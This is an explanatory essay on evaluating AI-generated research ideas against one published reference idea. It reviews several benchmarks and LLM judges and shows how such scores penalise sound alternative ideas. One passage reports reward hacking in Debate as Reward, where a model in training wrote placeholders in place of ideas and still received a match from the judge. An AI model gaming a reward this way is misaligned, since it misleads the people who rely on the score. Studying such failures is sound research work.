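# Scoring research ideas against a single reference, and the penalty on valid alternatives

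## How a generated research idea is compared with a published one

A research idea is a short statement of a problem and a proposed way to address it, written before anyone has done the work. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can write such ideas quickly and cheaply. Researchers who build these systems want to know which models produce better ideas, and some want to train models to improve their ideas. Both tasks require scoring the quality of an idea. One common method is to treat the idea in a published paper as the answer and measure how close the generated idea comes to it. The published idea is called the *reference idea*, and a score that depends only on closeness to it is a *single-reference score*.

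### Why ideas are hard to grade

Research ideas are hard to judge partly because a good one has to meet several criteria at once. *ScholarEval* (2025), a system that writes literature-based assessments of ideas, separates soundness (whether the existing literature supports the proposed method) from contribution (how far the idea advances on earlier research). A well-read person can attempt both judgments without running experiments. The value of an idea is harder to assess. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, call it "only weakly observable" when the idea is proposed, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run. Raters may still have to forecast the results. In *ScholarStack* (2026), for example, one of their tasks is to judge how likely the idea is to work better than existing baselines. Such forecasts often seem too generous. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026),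 in *Tree-of-Ideas*, cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which many machine-written ideas scored much lower after people had implemented them.

Expert review also takes a lot of labor. A 2024 comparison of human and machine ideas, also by Si and colleagues, involved 104 researchers for 49 proposals in each of three conditions. By contrast, Kong and colleagues describe an automated system that produced 100 complete papers in 228 hours.

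Reviewers also disagree, though the evidence is limited. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had three people choose the better of two research proposals. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.238, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The three were senior computer-science undergraduates working under time limits, so specialists may well agree more.

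A published paper is an appealing reference because its idea has already survived some scrutiny, it stays the same from one evaluation to the next, and comparing two short texts takes almost no effort.

### The usual construction

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, document the procedure in enough detail to follow it step by step.

1. **Choose published papers.** They started from 879 titles, namely the oral presentations at ICML 2026 (a large machine-learning conference) and papers from five Nature-family journals, and ended with 643 usable ones.
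2. **Fix the reference idea.** They use each paper's title and abstract as they stand. *MindFlow* (2026) describes a variant in which the researchers extract the paper's idea and rewrite it in the format that their own system produces, so that both texts have the same shape.
3. **Give the model only earlier material.** From the paper's bibliography they keep the works that appeared before the paper did, and show the model their titles and abstracts under neutral labels such as "ref-001". The model never sees the paper itself. Other benchmarks supply a research question, or a topic with a few papers that inspired the target, as AI Idea Bench 2025 does.
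4. **Collect the ideas.** Each model writes five distinct hypotheses per paper and names the references that support each one.
5. **Rate the similarity.** A different language model reads the reference and one hypothesis and returns a verdict of match or no match.

If $m_i$ is 1 when hypothesis $i$ matches and 0 when it does not, the score of a model on one paper is

$$\text{Match} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i ,$$

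and the score on the benchmark is the average over papers and judges. Some designs use grades where Chen and colleagues use a yes or no. AI Idea Bench 2025, as *SciDER* (2026) describes it, has a scale from 0 to 5. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) has four steps: unrelated (0), same general area (0.33), same technical direction (0.67) and same specific approach (1). The comparison there is with the papers that later cited the source paper, so it has several references to draw on, but the same scale would work with one.

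A model that produces a matching idea without having seen the reference has *recovered* it. Even the best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8, did this with only 13.3% of its hypotheses on average across six fields. The rate is higher when counted by paper. With the strongest model in each field, at least one of the five hypotheses matched for about 55% of the papers.

Step 3 only partly secures the condition "without having seen the reference", since a model may have seen the paper during training. In the example of a match that Chen and colleagues print, the reference is a paper that estimates how much language models memorise. The matching hypothesis, from the model Kimi K3, is to train models on random text, where there is nothing to learn except by memorising. The match is impressive, but Kimi K3 may have seen the paper, which had been public since 2025, because Chen and colleagues put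 the model's training cutoff at March 2026. They also checked the 236 papers that became public after that cutoff and found that single models still recovered some of the ideas, with a best average of 12.4%.

Chen and colleagues instruct the judge to accept a hypothesis that states the same core idea as the paper, even in different wording, as long as the problem and the mechanism are essentially the same. Their rubric excludes hypotheses that merely restate the bibliography, address a different question, or take a "related but alternate approach" that nobody would recognise as the paper's own. In their example of a failure, from physics, the reference paper tracks how a magnon condensate, a state in which magnetic waves in a solid behave as one, acquires a definite phase. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed to prepare two such condensates separately, let them overlap and look for interference fringes.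 The judges were not asked whether this experiment would be worth doing, and all of them said it did not match, which is correct under the rubric.

### Four ideas for one prompt

An invented example makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose the prompt is this: *Language models that answer questions from a long set of passages make more mistakes when the passage with the answer sits in the middle. How could one reduce these mistakes?* (The weakness is real; the published paper and the ideas below are made up for illustration.)

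| Idea | What it proposes | Sound? | Matches the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: the reordering idea | Rank the passages by relevance and place the most relevant ones at the beginning and the end | Yes | – |
| The paraphrase | Before the model reads anything, sort the material so that the strongest evidence comes first and last and the weakest fills the middle | Yes | Yes |
| The random-position idea | Train the model further on questions whose answering passage sits at a random position, so that it learns to use every position | Yes | No |
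| The repeated-vote idea | Put the same input to the model ten times with random variation switched off, and take the most frequent answer | No | No |

The random-position idea targets the cause of the mistakes and has an obvious test, which is to move the answering passage through the input and see whether accuracy evens out. It may take more resources than reordering or be less effective, but a competent supervisor would let a student try it. It is a *valid alternative*, a sound idea that answers the same prompt and differs from the reference in substance. The repeated-vote idea cannot work, because with random variation switched off the model gives the same answer ten times, so voting cannot correct a wrong answer.

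A yes-or-no similarity score gives zero to both the repeated-vote idea and the random-position idea. The repeated-vote idea deserves a zero because it is flawed, but it gets one only because it differs from the reference. For the random-position idea, the zero is a false negative. A graded score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On the four-step scale above, both ideas could be rated "same general area", and a bad idea can be rated above a good one. For example, a version of the reordering idea might rank passages by whether they contain the correct answer. That method is useless because nobody has the correct answer when the question is asked, but it could still score well because it closely resembles the reference.

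Wang and colleagues give a real example of how the result can depend on which paper is used as the reference. They had two models, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, propose a next step from a group of four conference papers on question answering over long texts. GLM-5's idea won when scored against one later paper, but GPT-5.2's won when a different later paper was used. They chose this single case to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

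### What an evaluation of ideas can measure

Similarity to a published idea is one of several quantities reported as idea evaluation. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of benchmarks for automated research, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish recovery of a published idea from expert ratings, and discuss the results of executed research separately. A fourth quantity is later impact, which Wang and colleagues list as a separate target.

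The construction above measures **recovery**, which is whether a model can get from a body of literature to the idea that one group of authors pursued next. Chen and colleagues present their benchmark only as a stress test of how well models understand literature, and write that open-ended idea generation will need other measures of success.

**Rated quality** is the score that people or models give an idea after reading it, on criteria such as novelty and feasibility, and it doesn't require a published answer. In the 2024 comparison by Si and colleagues, experts who did not know the source of each proposal rated the machine ideas as more novel than the human ones, and their feasibility ratings did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues caution that this compared machine ideas selected from a large sample with a single idea from each human.

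A research idea can be judged by its later impact, using papers published afterwards as evidence. HindSight, a 2026 benchmark, gives models only papers from before a cutoff date and scores their ideas against what researchers published after it. According to Kong and colleagues, the study found that language models used as raters overvalued ideas that sounded novel but never turned into influential work.

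**Results after execution** come from carrying the idea out. In MLRC-Bench, AI agents implement their proposed methods in seven machine-learning research competitions, and hidden tests measure the improvement. The correlation between the methods' novelty ratings and their measured effectiveness was almost zero (−0.06). A novelty rating is therefore a poor substitute for testing the method, although, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the low correlation does not make the ratings wrong, since a method can be new and fail.

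A model could therefore do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a low recovery score alone is weak evidence of low quality. In ArxivDIGESTables, a benchmark for a related task, models build tables comparing several papers and are scored on how many columns of a human-made table they reproduce. Human raters also scored the columns for usefulness, and those with no match in the human-made table did not score significantly lower than the rest. The corresponding test for research ideas would be to have experts rate the ideas that did not match the published one.

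### Judges, rewards and training

The verdicts in step 5 come from a *language-model judge*, a language model that receives instructions and the texts to assess, and returns a label or a score, often with a sentence of explanation. A *similarity judge* rates how closely an idea matches the reference. Other judges rate quality directly or choose between two ideas.

Model judges are cheap to run, but they have faults. Li and colleagues note that different models use the same scale differently, so one judge's 6 may be another's 8 even when they rank ideas alike. Verdicts can also depend on the order of presentation. Wang and colleagues had a judge compare 1,200 pairs of proposals twice, swapping the order the second time, and in 250 pairs it did not name the same winner both times. Where its verdict was stable and the human annotators had a clear majority, the judge agreed with them in 34 of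 39 cases. A similarity judge answers a narrower question, which should help, but Chen and colleagues report that Claude and GPT models systematically declared matches more readily than Kimi and GLM models. They have not yet compared any of their judges with human readers.

The same verdict can be used to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. This requires a way to score the answers but no example answers for the model to copy. When a similarity judge does the scoring, its rating is a *similarity reward*.

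One widespread method of this type is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), where "policy" is the technical word for the model in training. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers. The procedure computes the average reward of the group and compares every answer with it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and the division by the group's standard deviation only sets the scale. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to the distance.

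Suppose the model answers the prompt about long passages with the paraphrase, the random-position idea and the repeated-vote idea, and the judge gives them 1, 0 and 0. The average is one third. Subtracting it from each reward gives +2/3 for the paraphrase and −1/3 for each of the other two, before scaling, so the training step discourages the sound alternative as much as the idea that cannot work. If the group contained only those two, both rewards would equal the average of zero, and the prompt would not contribute to the model's update.

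## How current systems decide that an idea matches

The designer of a single-reference score decides what the model may read before it answers, which text serves as the reference, and how much difference the judge may overlook. These choices determine how much the score penalizes a valid alternative. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to rate each generated idea from 1 to 10. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) scores each idea as 1 or 0. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports six separate scores, some of which do not use the published idea at all.

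### What the model reads and what it must match

He-Yueya and colleagues call their task *insight anticipation*. The model receives summaries of two older papers, the *parents*, and must state the insight of a later paper that combined them. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that played Go at a superhuman level. One parent shows that deep neural networks can predict promising actions, and the other shows that a program can improve its decisions through self-play. The insight is to use such networks to choose moves and evaluate positions, and then to improve the networks through self-play.

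The GiantsBench dataset comes from 17,839 preprints with at least two citations each. A language model, gemini-2.5-flash, read each paper, named two cited works whose ideas the paper combines, and explained what the combination adds. A second model, gemini-3-pro, rewrote the explanation to remove mentions of the citing paper, and this rewritten text is the reference. Papers on language processing from before July 2023 form the training set (10,335 examples). Later papers, from fields as different as economics and physics, form the test set (7,504 examples).

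The reference can be a minor part of the paper. He-Yueya and colleagues define an insight as a paper's primary advance, but their instructions to gemini-2.5-flash allow any technique or design choice that drew on both parent papers. A model that works out the paper's main idea could therefore score badly too.

Where the same two parents had led to several later papers, He-Yueya and colleagues kept only the insight of the most cited one, to favour insights with more impact. The dropped insights had passed the same filter of two citations. Some of them may repeat the insight that was kept. Those that differ are very strong candidates for valid alternatives, since researchers had already carried them out and published the results, yet a model that proposes one of them gets a low rating. The rule also tends to keep the earliest paper, because older papers have had more time to collect citations.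 He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is "just one of many possible subsequent ideas". With little extra work, they could have scored the dropped insights against the ones they kept to find out how the judge treats other possible ideas.

They also compare the task to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the input is the later paper, and the summaries of its parents are the compressed version. The comparison fits recovery well, but it also shows why recovery is a poor measure of quality, because an autoencoder has exactly one right output. The summaries also leave out anything the later paper drew from elsewhere, such as a third paper, a failed experiment or its authors' taste, so a model can only guess it.

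Salimi and colleagues give the model much less information, just a single research question. For the ICLR 2024 papers in their dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro derives the question from the title and abstract, with instructions to remove every hint of the solution and ideally to use fewer than twenty words. For ResearchAgent, a system that drafts research ideas from the literature, the question is "How can the generation of novel scientific research ideas be automated and accelerated?" Both *MindFlow* and *Tree-of-Ideas* would be reasonable answers, but only ResearchAgent's abstract would count as right. The hints have to be removed because a question that gave away the solution would test nothing. However, removing them also allows many more sound answers, and the reference covers only one.

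Qiu and colleagues start from 3,495 *target papers*, drawn from the top 2% of ICLR 2025, the highlights, spotlights and oral presentations of four other AI conferences from 2024, and long and main papers from three language-processing conferences of the same year. They removed papers public before October 3, 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4o version they used to run every system. For each target, DeepSeek V3 listed the ten works that the paper cites most, and two experienced researchers chose five of them as its inspirations. A system under test receives the target's topic and material from these five papers. The reference consists of the target's motivation and experimental plan, both without method names.

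The topic can reveal much of the idea. MuseChat, one of the targets, recommends music for videos and lets users state their preferences in a dialogue. Its topic, "a conversational music recommendation system for videos", already includes the dialogue. Such a prompt makes the idea easier to recover and leaves less room for alternatives than the bare questions of Salimi and colleagues.

The dataset is still in use. *MindFlow*, from October 2026, builds its own benchmark on the same papers, with 70% for training and 30% for validation. It calls the idea extracted from each target the "expert-written ground-truth reference".

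### What counts as the same idea

The judge in GIANTS receives the reference and the generated insight but not the parent papers, so it could not check whether a different insight also follows from the parents, even if its instructions included that. Its instructions are to compare the mechanism, the causal logic and the main contribution. A rating of 1 or 2 means the ideas are unrelated, and 3 or 4 means the generated idea shares the reference's topic but not its actual insight. A 5 or 6 means a partial overlap that misses at least one core mechanism or rests on different assumptions. A 7 or 8 means a strong match with minor differences, and a 9 or 10 means the ideas are practically or fully identical.

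Two of the rules affect valid alternatives. A "reasonable extension" of the reference does not count as the same idea, and the judge has to lower the rating of a statement that proposes a new framework or direction. These rules make sense for a similarity judge, which might otherwise give a 7 to anything plausible on the right topic. But the rating is an odd measure of quality, because nothing that an idea adds to the reference can raise it, and some additions lower it.

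In the invented example about long passages, the reference puts the most relevant passages at the beginning and the end. A student might instead measure which positions a given model handles worst, and then put the least relevant passages there. This *measured-position idea* is arguably better than the reference because it doesn't rely on the weak spot always being in the middle. But it would score 7 or 8 at best, because it counts as a reasonable extension with a changed assumption.

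Salimi and colleagues use three copies of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with different instructions. Two of them, the Analysts, each list the core methodological elements of the paper's abstract and check which ones the generated idea contains. They ignore datasets and evaluation metrics, and they have to point out any critical element that is absent, replaced or contradicted. The Analysts comment on each other's assessments over several rounds. The third copy, the Evaluator, reads the discussion and returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match. It is instructed to declare a match even if some main parts agree and others differ.

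In one of their worked examples, the question is how to improve estimates of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The abstract proposes normalizing flows, invertible transformations that turn a simple probability distribution into a complex one, and adds a theoretical justification and an application to experimental design. The generated idea also uses normalizing flows but leaves out the theory and the application. One Analyst first leaned towards 0 because of these gaps. The other replied that the gaps were secondary, the first changed its assessment, and the Evaluator returned a 1. The discussion covered only how much of the reference an idea has to contain. If the idea had solved the problem without normalizing flows, no role in this set-up would have involved checking whether the other method could work.

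The closest counterpart in AI Idea Bench is *idea-to-idea matching*. DeepSeek V3 compares the motivation and the experimental plan with those of the target and rates each separately. Qiu and colleagues define the score on a range from 0 to 5, although the instructions for the judge start at 1. A system submits several ideas $i_1, \dots, i_n$ (two in their experiments), and only the best one counts:

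$$S = \max_{j} F(i_j, \text{target}) ,$$

where $F$ is the judge's rating. A system therefore loses nothing by submitting a valid alternative if its other idea comes close to the target.

The ratings are also more generous. Two motivations that share a problem domain but take different approaches get a 3. For experimental plans, the judge considers whether both address the same problem "even if solutions differ". Two plans with the same problem and structure but different theories can get a 4.

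Applying the three sets of instructions by hand to the invented ideas gives roughly the ratings below. For the last column, every plan is assumed to test its method by moving the answering passage to different positions in the input and measuring accuracy.

| Idea | Sound? | GIANTS (1 to 10) | Debate as Reward (0 or 1) | AI Idea Bench, plan (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paraphrase | Yes | 9–10 | 1 | 5 |
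| The measured-position idea | Yes | 7–8 at best | 1 | 4 |
| The random-position idea | Yes | 3–4 | 0 | 3–4 |
| The repeated-vote idea | No | 3–4 | 0 | 3–4 |

The random-position idea gets substantial credit only in the last column, and there the repeated-vote idea, which cannot work, gets just as much.

### What a low rating means

Models without special training received low ratings on the GiantsBench test set. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, gemini-2.5-pro 4.65 and gemini-3-pro 4.43, each with a standard error of 0.03. These averages lie between "same topic" and "partial overlap" on the scale above, though a few strong matches among many misses could produce the same average as uniform near misses. He-Yueya and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B on the rating itself and reached 5.97.

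Surprisingly, the small model did slightly better than the two large ones. He-Yueya and colleagues conclude that the ability to combine papers does not simply improve with model size, and that models need specialised training for it. They may be right, but the ratings could also reflect a fault in the benchmark, if the larger models more often propose something sound that the later paper did not do. The gap between models varies a lot by field. In papers on computers and society, gemini-3-pro averaged 3.82 against 4.87 for Qwen3-4B, while in statistics it was ahead, at 5.68 against 5.45. Favouritism is an unlikely cause, since the judge was gemini-3-pro and it rated its own insights lowest overall. The models also ran under different settings, Qwen3-4B with some random variation and the Gemini models with none. Expert ratings of the low-scoring insights would help to decide between these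 explanations.

### What the human checks cover

He-Yueya and colleagues compared their judge with human raters. Two computer science PhD students rated 60 generated insights for similarity to the reference, 30 from Qwen3-4B and 30 from its trained version. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the students' average ratings was 0.761. This coefficient compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 60 items the uncertainty is considerable (a rough 95% interval is 0.63 to 0.85), but the agreement is clearly better than chance.

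The students used exactly the same scale and rules as the judge, including the rules on extensions and new directions. They therefore had to give a low rating to any insight that was sound but different from the reference, and that low rating counted as agreement. The correlation is good evidence that the judge measures similarity roughly as people do under the same instructions, but it is no evidence that insights with high ratings are better research ideas. Testing that would require correlating the judge's ratings with ratings of soundness or promise from experts who had not seen the reference. Ratings from two computer scientists are also thin support for a benchmark that extends to economics and quantitative biology.

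Salimi and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly because they had seen a weak one fail. During training, their model began to produce texts with a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge, which was given the research question and the abstract, wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it closely matched the abstract and returned a 1. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task.

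To compare judges, they collected 177 triples from their training runs, each consisting of a research question, an abstract and a generated idea, and included cases of reward hacking. Seven experts labelled each triple by majority vote. Two figures summarise how a judge does against these labels. *Precision* is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the true matches that it finds. The first judge, a single call to the model, had a precision of 0.85. A version with one Analyst reached 0.906, and the final version with two Analysts and an Evaluator reached 1.00. Salimi and colleagues give the recall in an appendix, as an average over five runs:

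| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical similarity of the texts (embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Checklist of methodological elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (final) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The final judge misses 70% of the true matches. It never gives a 1 to an idea that does not match, so all its errors are missed matches. These errors make up 22% of the 177 verdicts, so the true matches must be about 0.22/0.70 = 31% of the set, or some 55 ideas. The single-call judge rewarded about 27 of these, along with 5 ideas that did not match. The final judge rewarded about 17 of them and no others. Salimi and colleagues thus lost about ten correct rewards in removing five wrong ones, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

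They made this trade on purpose. In their view, failing to reward some valid ideas does less harm in training than rewarding bad ones, because a model rewarded for a trick will learn it. That priority is sensible given the placeholders. Other versions of the judge balanced precision and recall differently. With three Analysts, precision was 0.962 and recall 0.372, and one design without the Evaluator had perfect precision but found only 3.3% of the matches.

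The precision of 1.00 is uncertain because it rests on about 17 positive verdicts per run, always on the same 177 triples. With so few verdicts, a judge whose true precision is 0.85 could score 1.00 by luck. Salimi and colleagues also tried more than fifty prompting strategies and tested every change on these triples, so the best-scoring strategy probably performs better on them than it would on new ones.

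The table does not count the rejection of a valid alternative as an error. The judge has to decide whether the idea matches the abstract, so a 0 counts as correct for a sound idea with a different method. In training, such an idea gets the same 0 as a bad one or a match that the judge missed.

Salimi and colleagues chose similarity as the reward because, they argue, language models detect it more reliably than novelty. They cite a 2023 paper on language models as judges of chatbot answers, which is indirect support at best. The claim is still plausible, because a judge needs only the two texts to recognise similarity, whereas novelty depends on everything else that people have published. The argument addresses which quantity a model can measure well, but not the quality of the ideas. They acknowledge among their limitations that the reward might favour proposals that resemble well-known literature.

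### Scores with and without the target paper

Three of the six scores in AI Idea Bench require information from the target paper, and the rest use other points of comparison. The ranges below cover the four idea-generation systems that Qiu and colleagues tested, except that the figures for experimental plans exclude SCIPIP, which doesn't produce detailed ones.

| Score | What the judge or formula compares the idea with | Range of results |
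|---|---|---|
| Idea-to-idea matching | The target's motivation and plan | Motivation 2.44–3.59, plan 2.02–2.73 |
| Multiple choice | The target and three other papers | Motivation 0.51–0.61, plan 0.38–0.46 |
| Idea-to-topic matching | The target's topic | 4.97–5.00 |
| Competition | The other systems' ideas on the same topic | 11,553–29,345 points |
| Novelty | Older and newer papers on the topic | 24.65–26.08 |
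| Feasibility | Citations of papers related to the idea's parts | 0.121–0.168 |

In the multiple-choice test, the judge reads a generated idea and picks the closest of four papers: the target, the two earlier papers that most resemble it, and the paper most similar to all the targets in the dataset. A system succeeds if the judge picks the target for at least one of its ideas. This is the mildest of the rules that use the published idea, because a valid alternative only has to be closer to the target than to the other three papers. For the same reason, success is only weak evidence of a match. If the judge picked at random for each of two ideas, a system would succeed in $1 - (3/4)^2$, or 44%, of cases. For experimental plans, one system fell below that level (38%) and the other two were barely above it (45% and 46%), although the chance level would be lower if a system's two ideas were nearly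 the same.

Idea-to-topic matching does not penalise valid alternatives, since they address the same topic by definition. But it barely distinguishes between the systems, because all of them score almost exactly 5.

The other three scores do without the target's idea, though they still use its topic, for example to search for related papers. To compute novelty, Qiu and colleagues divide these papers at October 3, 2023 and use the formula

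$$S_N = \frac{(1 + cd)\, cc}{1 + hd} ,$$

where $cd$ is the idea's difference from the newer papers, $hd$ its difference from the older ones, and $cc$ the citation count of the newer papers. Read literally, the formula lowers the novelty of an idea that is far from older work, which can hardly be the intention. It makes more sense if $cd$ and $hd$ stand for closeness. An idea then scores well when it is unlike older papers and like newer ones that many people cite. But that would be similarity to published work again, with many references in place of one, and a sound idea that nobody has pursued since 2023 would get little credit for being new.

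For feasibility, they break an idea into single concepts and search for papers on each. They convert a paper's number of citations $x$ into an influence of $1 - e^{-x/50}$, so 35 citations give about 0.5. Older citations count for less, and the score is the average over the papers found. Zhang and colleagues object that citations don't measure whether a method suits the step in question or whether the steps fit together, and that nobody has calibrated these scores against judgments of feasibility. For example, taking the majority of several answers is a much-cited technique, so the repeated-vote idea would probably get a good feasibility score, although it is useless when random variation is turned off.

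The competition comes closest to judging quality. DeepSeek V3 compares the systems' ideas in pairs and picks a winner according to novelty, significance, quality, feasibility, clarity and relevance to the topic. An idea doesn't lose points here for being different from the target.

The two kinds of score lead to different rankings. In idea-to-idea matching, AI-Scientist came first (3.59 for motivation), followed by VIRSCI (2.94) and AI-Researcher (2.81), and the order was the same for experimental plans. In the competition, the order of these three was reversed. AI-Researcher won with 29,345 points, ahead of VIRSCI with 23,787 and AI-Scientist with 19,195. SCIPIP came last both times. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, and a single model judges the competition and may be swayed by good writing. Qiu and colleagues attribute AI-Scientist's closeness to the targets to a step that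 ranks the input papers by their relevance to the topic. This step helps a system find the target's idea but does not necessarily give it better ideas.

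## When a sound idea is marked wrong, and when that changes a comparison

In AI Idea Bench, AI-Scientist came closest to the published ideas but lost to two other systems when a judge compared the systems' ideas directly. This can happen when a system produces many good ideas that differ from the published ones. A score can reject most sound ideas and still put two systems in the right order, so how often it rejects them doesn't by itself show whether it ranks systems wrongly.

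### What counts as a false negative

For a prompt $x$, let $V(x)$ be the set of all sound ideas that answer it. The reference $y^*$ is one member of this set, assuming that the published paper is itself sound. Let $M(y^*)$ contain $y^*$ and every idea that is the same in substance, such as a paraphrase. If the score $s(y, y^*)$ treats everything below a threshold $t$ as a failure, a generated idea $y$ is a false negative when

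$$y \in V(x), \quad y \notin M(y^*) \quad \text{and} \quad s(y, y^*) < t .$$

The definition depends on what "sound" means. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask only whether the planned experiments can properly test the hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true. The repeated-vote idea from the invented example could pass by this standard even though the method cannot work, because comparing accuracy with and without voting is a good way to test it. $V(x)$ therefore also requires that the method could work, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. An idea can meet both conditions and still fail when someone tries it.

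A sound idea can also get a low score because the judge fails to recognise that it matches the reference, as would happen if the paraphrase got a zero. A better judge would correct that mistake but would not help the random-position idea, which differs from the reference. A zero for the repeated-vote idea is not a false negative, because that idea is not in $V(x)$.

Partial credit doesn't solve the problem, because the random-position idea and the repeated-vote idea get about the same amount. Lowering the threshold enough to pass the first would also pass the second.

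A judge's precision does not reveal the false-negative rate either, since it concerns only matches. Let $m$ be the share of sound ideas that match the reference, and $r$ the share of those matches that the judge finds. If the judge never rewards an idea that doesn't match, the share of sound ideas that get a zero is

$$1 - r\,m .$$

With $r = 0.30$, the recall of the final judge in *Debate as Reward*, the share of sound ideas marked wrong is 70% if every sound idea matches the reference and 97% if one in ten does. For a perfect judge, with $r = 1$, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because nobody knows $m$, the share of sound ideas that match. Salimi and colleagues could have estimated $m$ by having the seven experts who read their 177 ideas also label each one for soundness. About 122 of the ideas did not match. Some of those were placeholders or other attempts to trick the judge, but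 the second label would have shown how many of the rest were valid alternatives.

### When recovery gives the right order

Suppose for now that every match is sound. A system's recovery is then the share of its ideas that are sound, $S$, times the share of those sound ideas that match the reference:

$$\text{Recovery} = S \times m .$$

Two invented systems show how this can go wrong.

| Per 100 ideas | System A | System B |
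|---|---|---|
| Sound and matching the reference | 12 | 18 |
| Sound but different (valid alternatives) | 48 | 12 |
| Unsound | 40 | 70 |
| Recovery | 12% | 18% |
| Share of ideas that are sound ($S$) | 60% | 30% |
| Share of sound ideas that match ($m$) | 20% | 60% |

B wins on recovery, although A has twice as many sound ideas. Recovery puts A first only if $S_A m_A > S_B m_B$, or equivalently

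$$\frac{S_A}{S_B} > \frac{m_B}{m_A} .$$

A has twice B's share of sound ideas, so it scores higher as long as B's sound ideas match the reference less than twice as often as A's. Here they match three times as often, so B scores higher. If both systems' sound ideas match equally often, $m$ cancels out and the scores always rank the systems correctly.

This holds even if $m$ is tiny. If only 5% of each system's sound ideas matched, the score would mark the other 95% wrong, but A would still lead by 3 matches to 1.5. A high false-negative rate therefore harms a comparison less than a rate that differs between the systems.

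Some matches will be unsound, like the version of the reordering idea that needs the correct answer in advance. If only a share $q$ of the matches is sound, recovery equals $S\,m/q$, so a system that produces many unsound near-copies of the reference gets an extra advantage.

### Do different systems match equally often?

Equal match rates are plausible when two systems explore the same directions and differ only in how carefully they develop them. For example, if a team adds a final check that discards ideas with broken experiments, and the check treats all directions alike, $S$ rises while the match rate $m$ stays the same, so the rise in recovery reflects a real improvement. Equal match rates are less likely for models from different developers or systems that read different papers, because they may favour different directions.

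There is some evidence that models differ in this way. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) had nine models propose ideas from the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the published and proposed ideas into seven categories by why they seemed worth pursuing. One category, ideas that connect separate lines of work, made up 12.1% of the published ideas but between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's ideas.

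Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which asked the models to look for gaps across the papers. But the models also differed from each other on the same prompt. To reproduce the published distribution, 34.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ideas would have to move to another category, compared with 52.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. If a match requires the same category, at most 65% of Gemini's ideas and 48% of GPT-OSS-120B's could match their references. These ceilings include unsound ideas and are far above the match rates in the *Reconstruction* benchmark, so they don't predict actual scores. Still, ceilings this different give little reason to expect equal match rates.

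Ideas can differ from published ones without being worse. GPT-5.4-mini also rated, from 0 to 3, how precisely each idea identifies the obstacle it addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60 and the published ideas 2.56, even though 35.1% of Claude's ideas would have to change category to match the published distribution. This is only weak evidence that many of the unusual ideas are reasonable, because the ratings come from a model and an idea can identify an obstacle precisely without being sound.

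*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) comes closer to testing the condition. Two systems, both using Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote 100 ideas on ten AI topics. One started from a specific paper and retrieved related work, while the other received only the topic name. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and counted a match when the numerical similarity of the texts was at least 0.96. At least one paper matched 81% of the ideas from the system with retrieval, compared with 42% from the system without it. A Qwen3-32B judge nevertheless rated the two sets almost the same overall, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

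If the judge's ratings tracked soundness, the two systems would have about the same $S$, and their values of $m$ would differ by a factor of almost two. Jiang concludes instead that the retrieval system has better ideas and that the judge's ratings miss this. The data can't distinguish between these readings, because no experts rated the ideas. An idea that starts from a specific paper will probably resemble that paper's successors whether or not the idea is better, which favours the first reading. But the judge rated the retrieval ideas as more feasible (7.68 against 7.09), which fits Jiang's view. The gap between the systems also depends on the threshold, since almost all ideas from both match at a threshold of 0.93 or lower.

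### The case for a single reference

A supporter of single-reference scores can accept all this and reply that nobody should read much into one low score. The probability that an idea is sound, given that it did not match, is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{S(1-m)}{1-S\,m} .$$

For system A this is 55%, slightly below the 60% for all its ideas. For system B it is 15%, half the 30% for all its ideas. A miss is therefore weak evidence against an idea when few sound ideas match the reference, and stronger evidence when most do. A match is more informative in both cases, because the idea then matches one that researchers have carried out and published.

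Averaging over thousands of prompts removes luck, such as a sound idea that happens to coincide with the published one, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference in $m$. With one idea for each of 100 prompts, B's lead of 6 percentage points is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 7,504 prompts, the size of the GiantsBench test set, the same lead is about ten standard errors. The larger benchmark would correctly show that B recovers more published ideas, but anyone who treated recovery as a measure of soundness would become more confident in a wrong conclusion. If the match rates were equal, the same averaging would make the right conclusion nearly certain.

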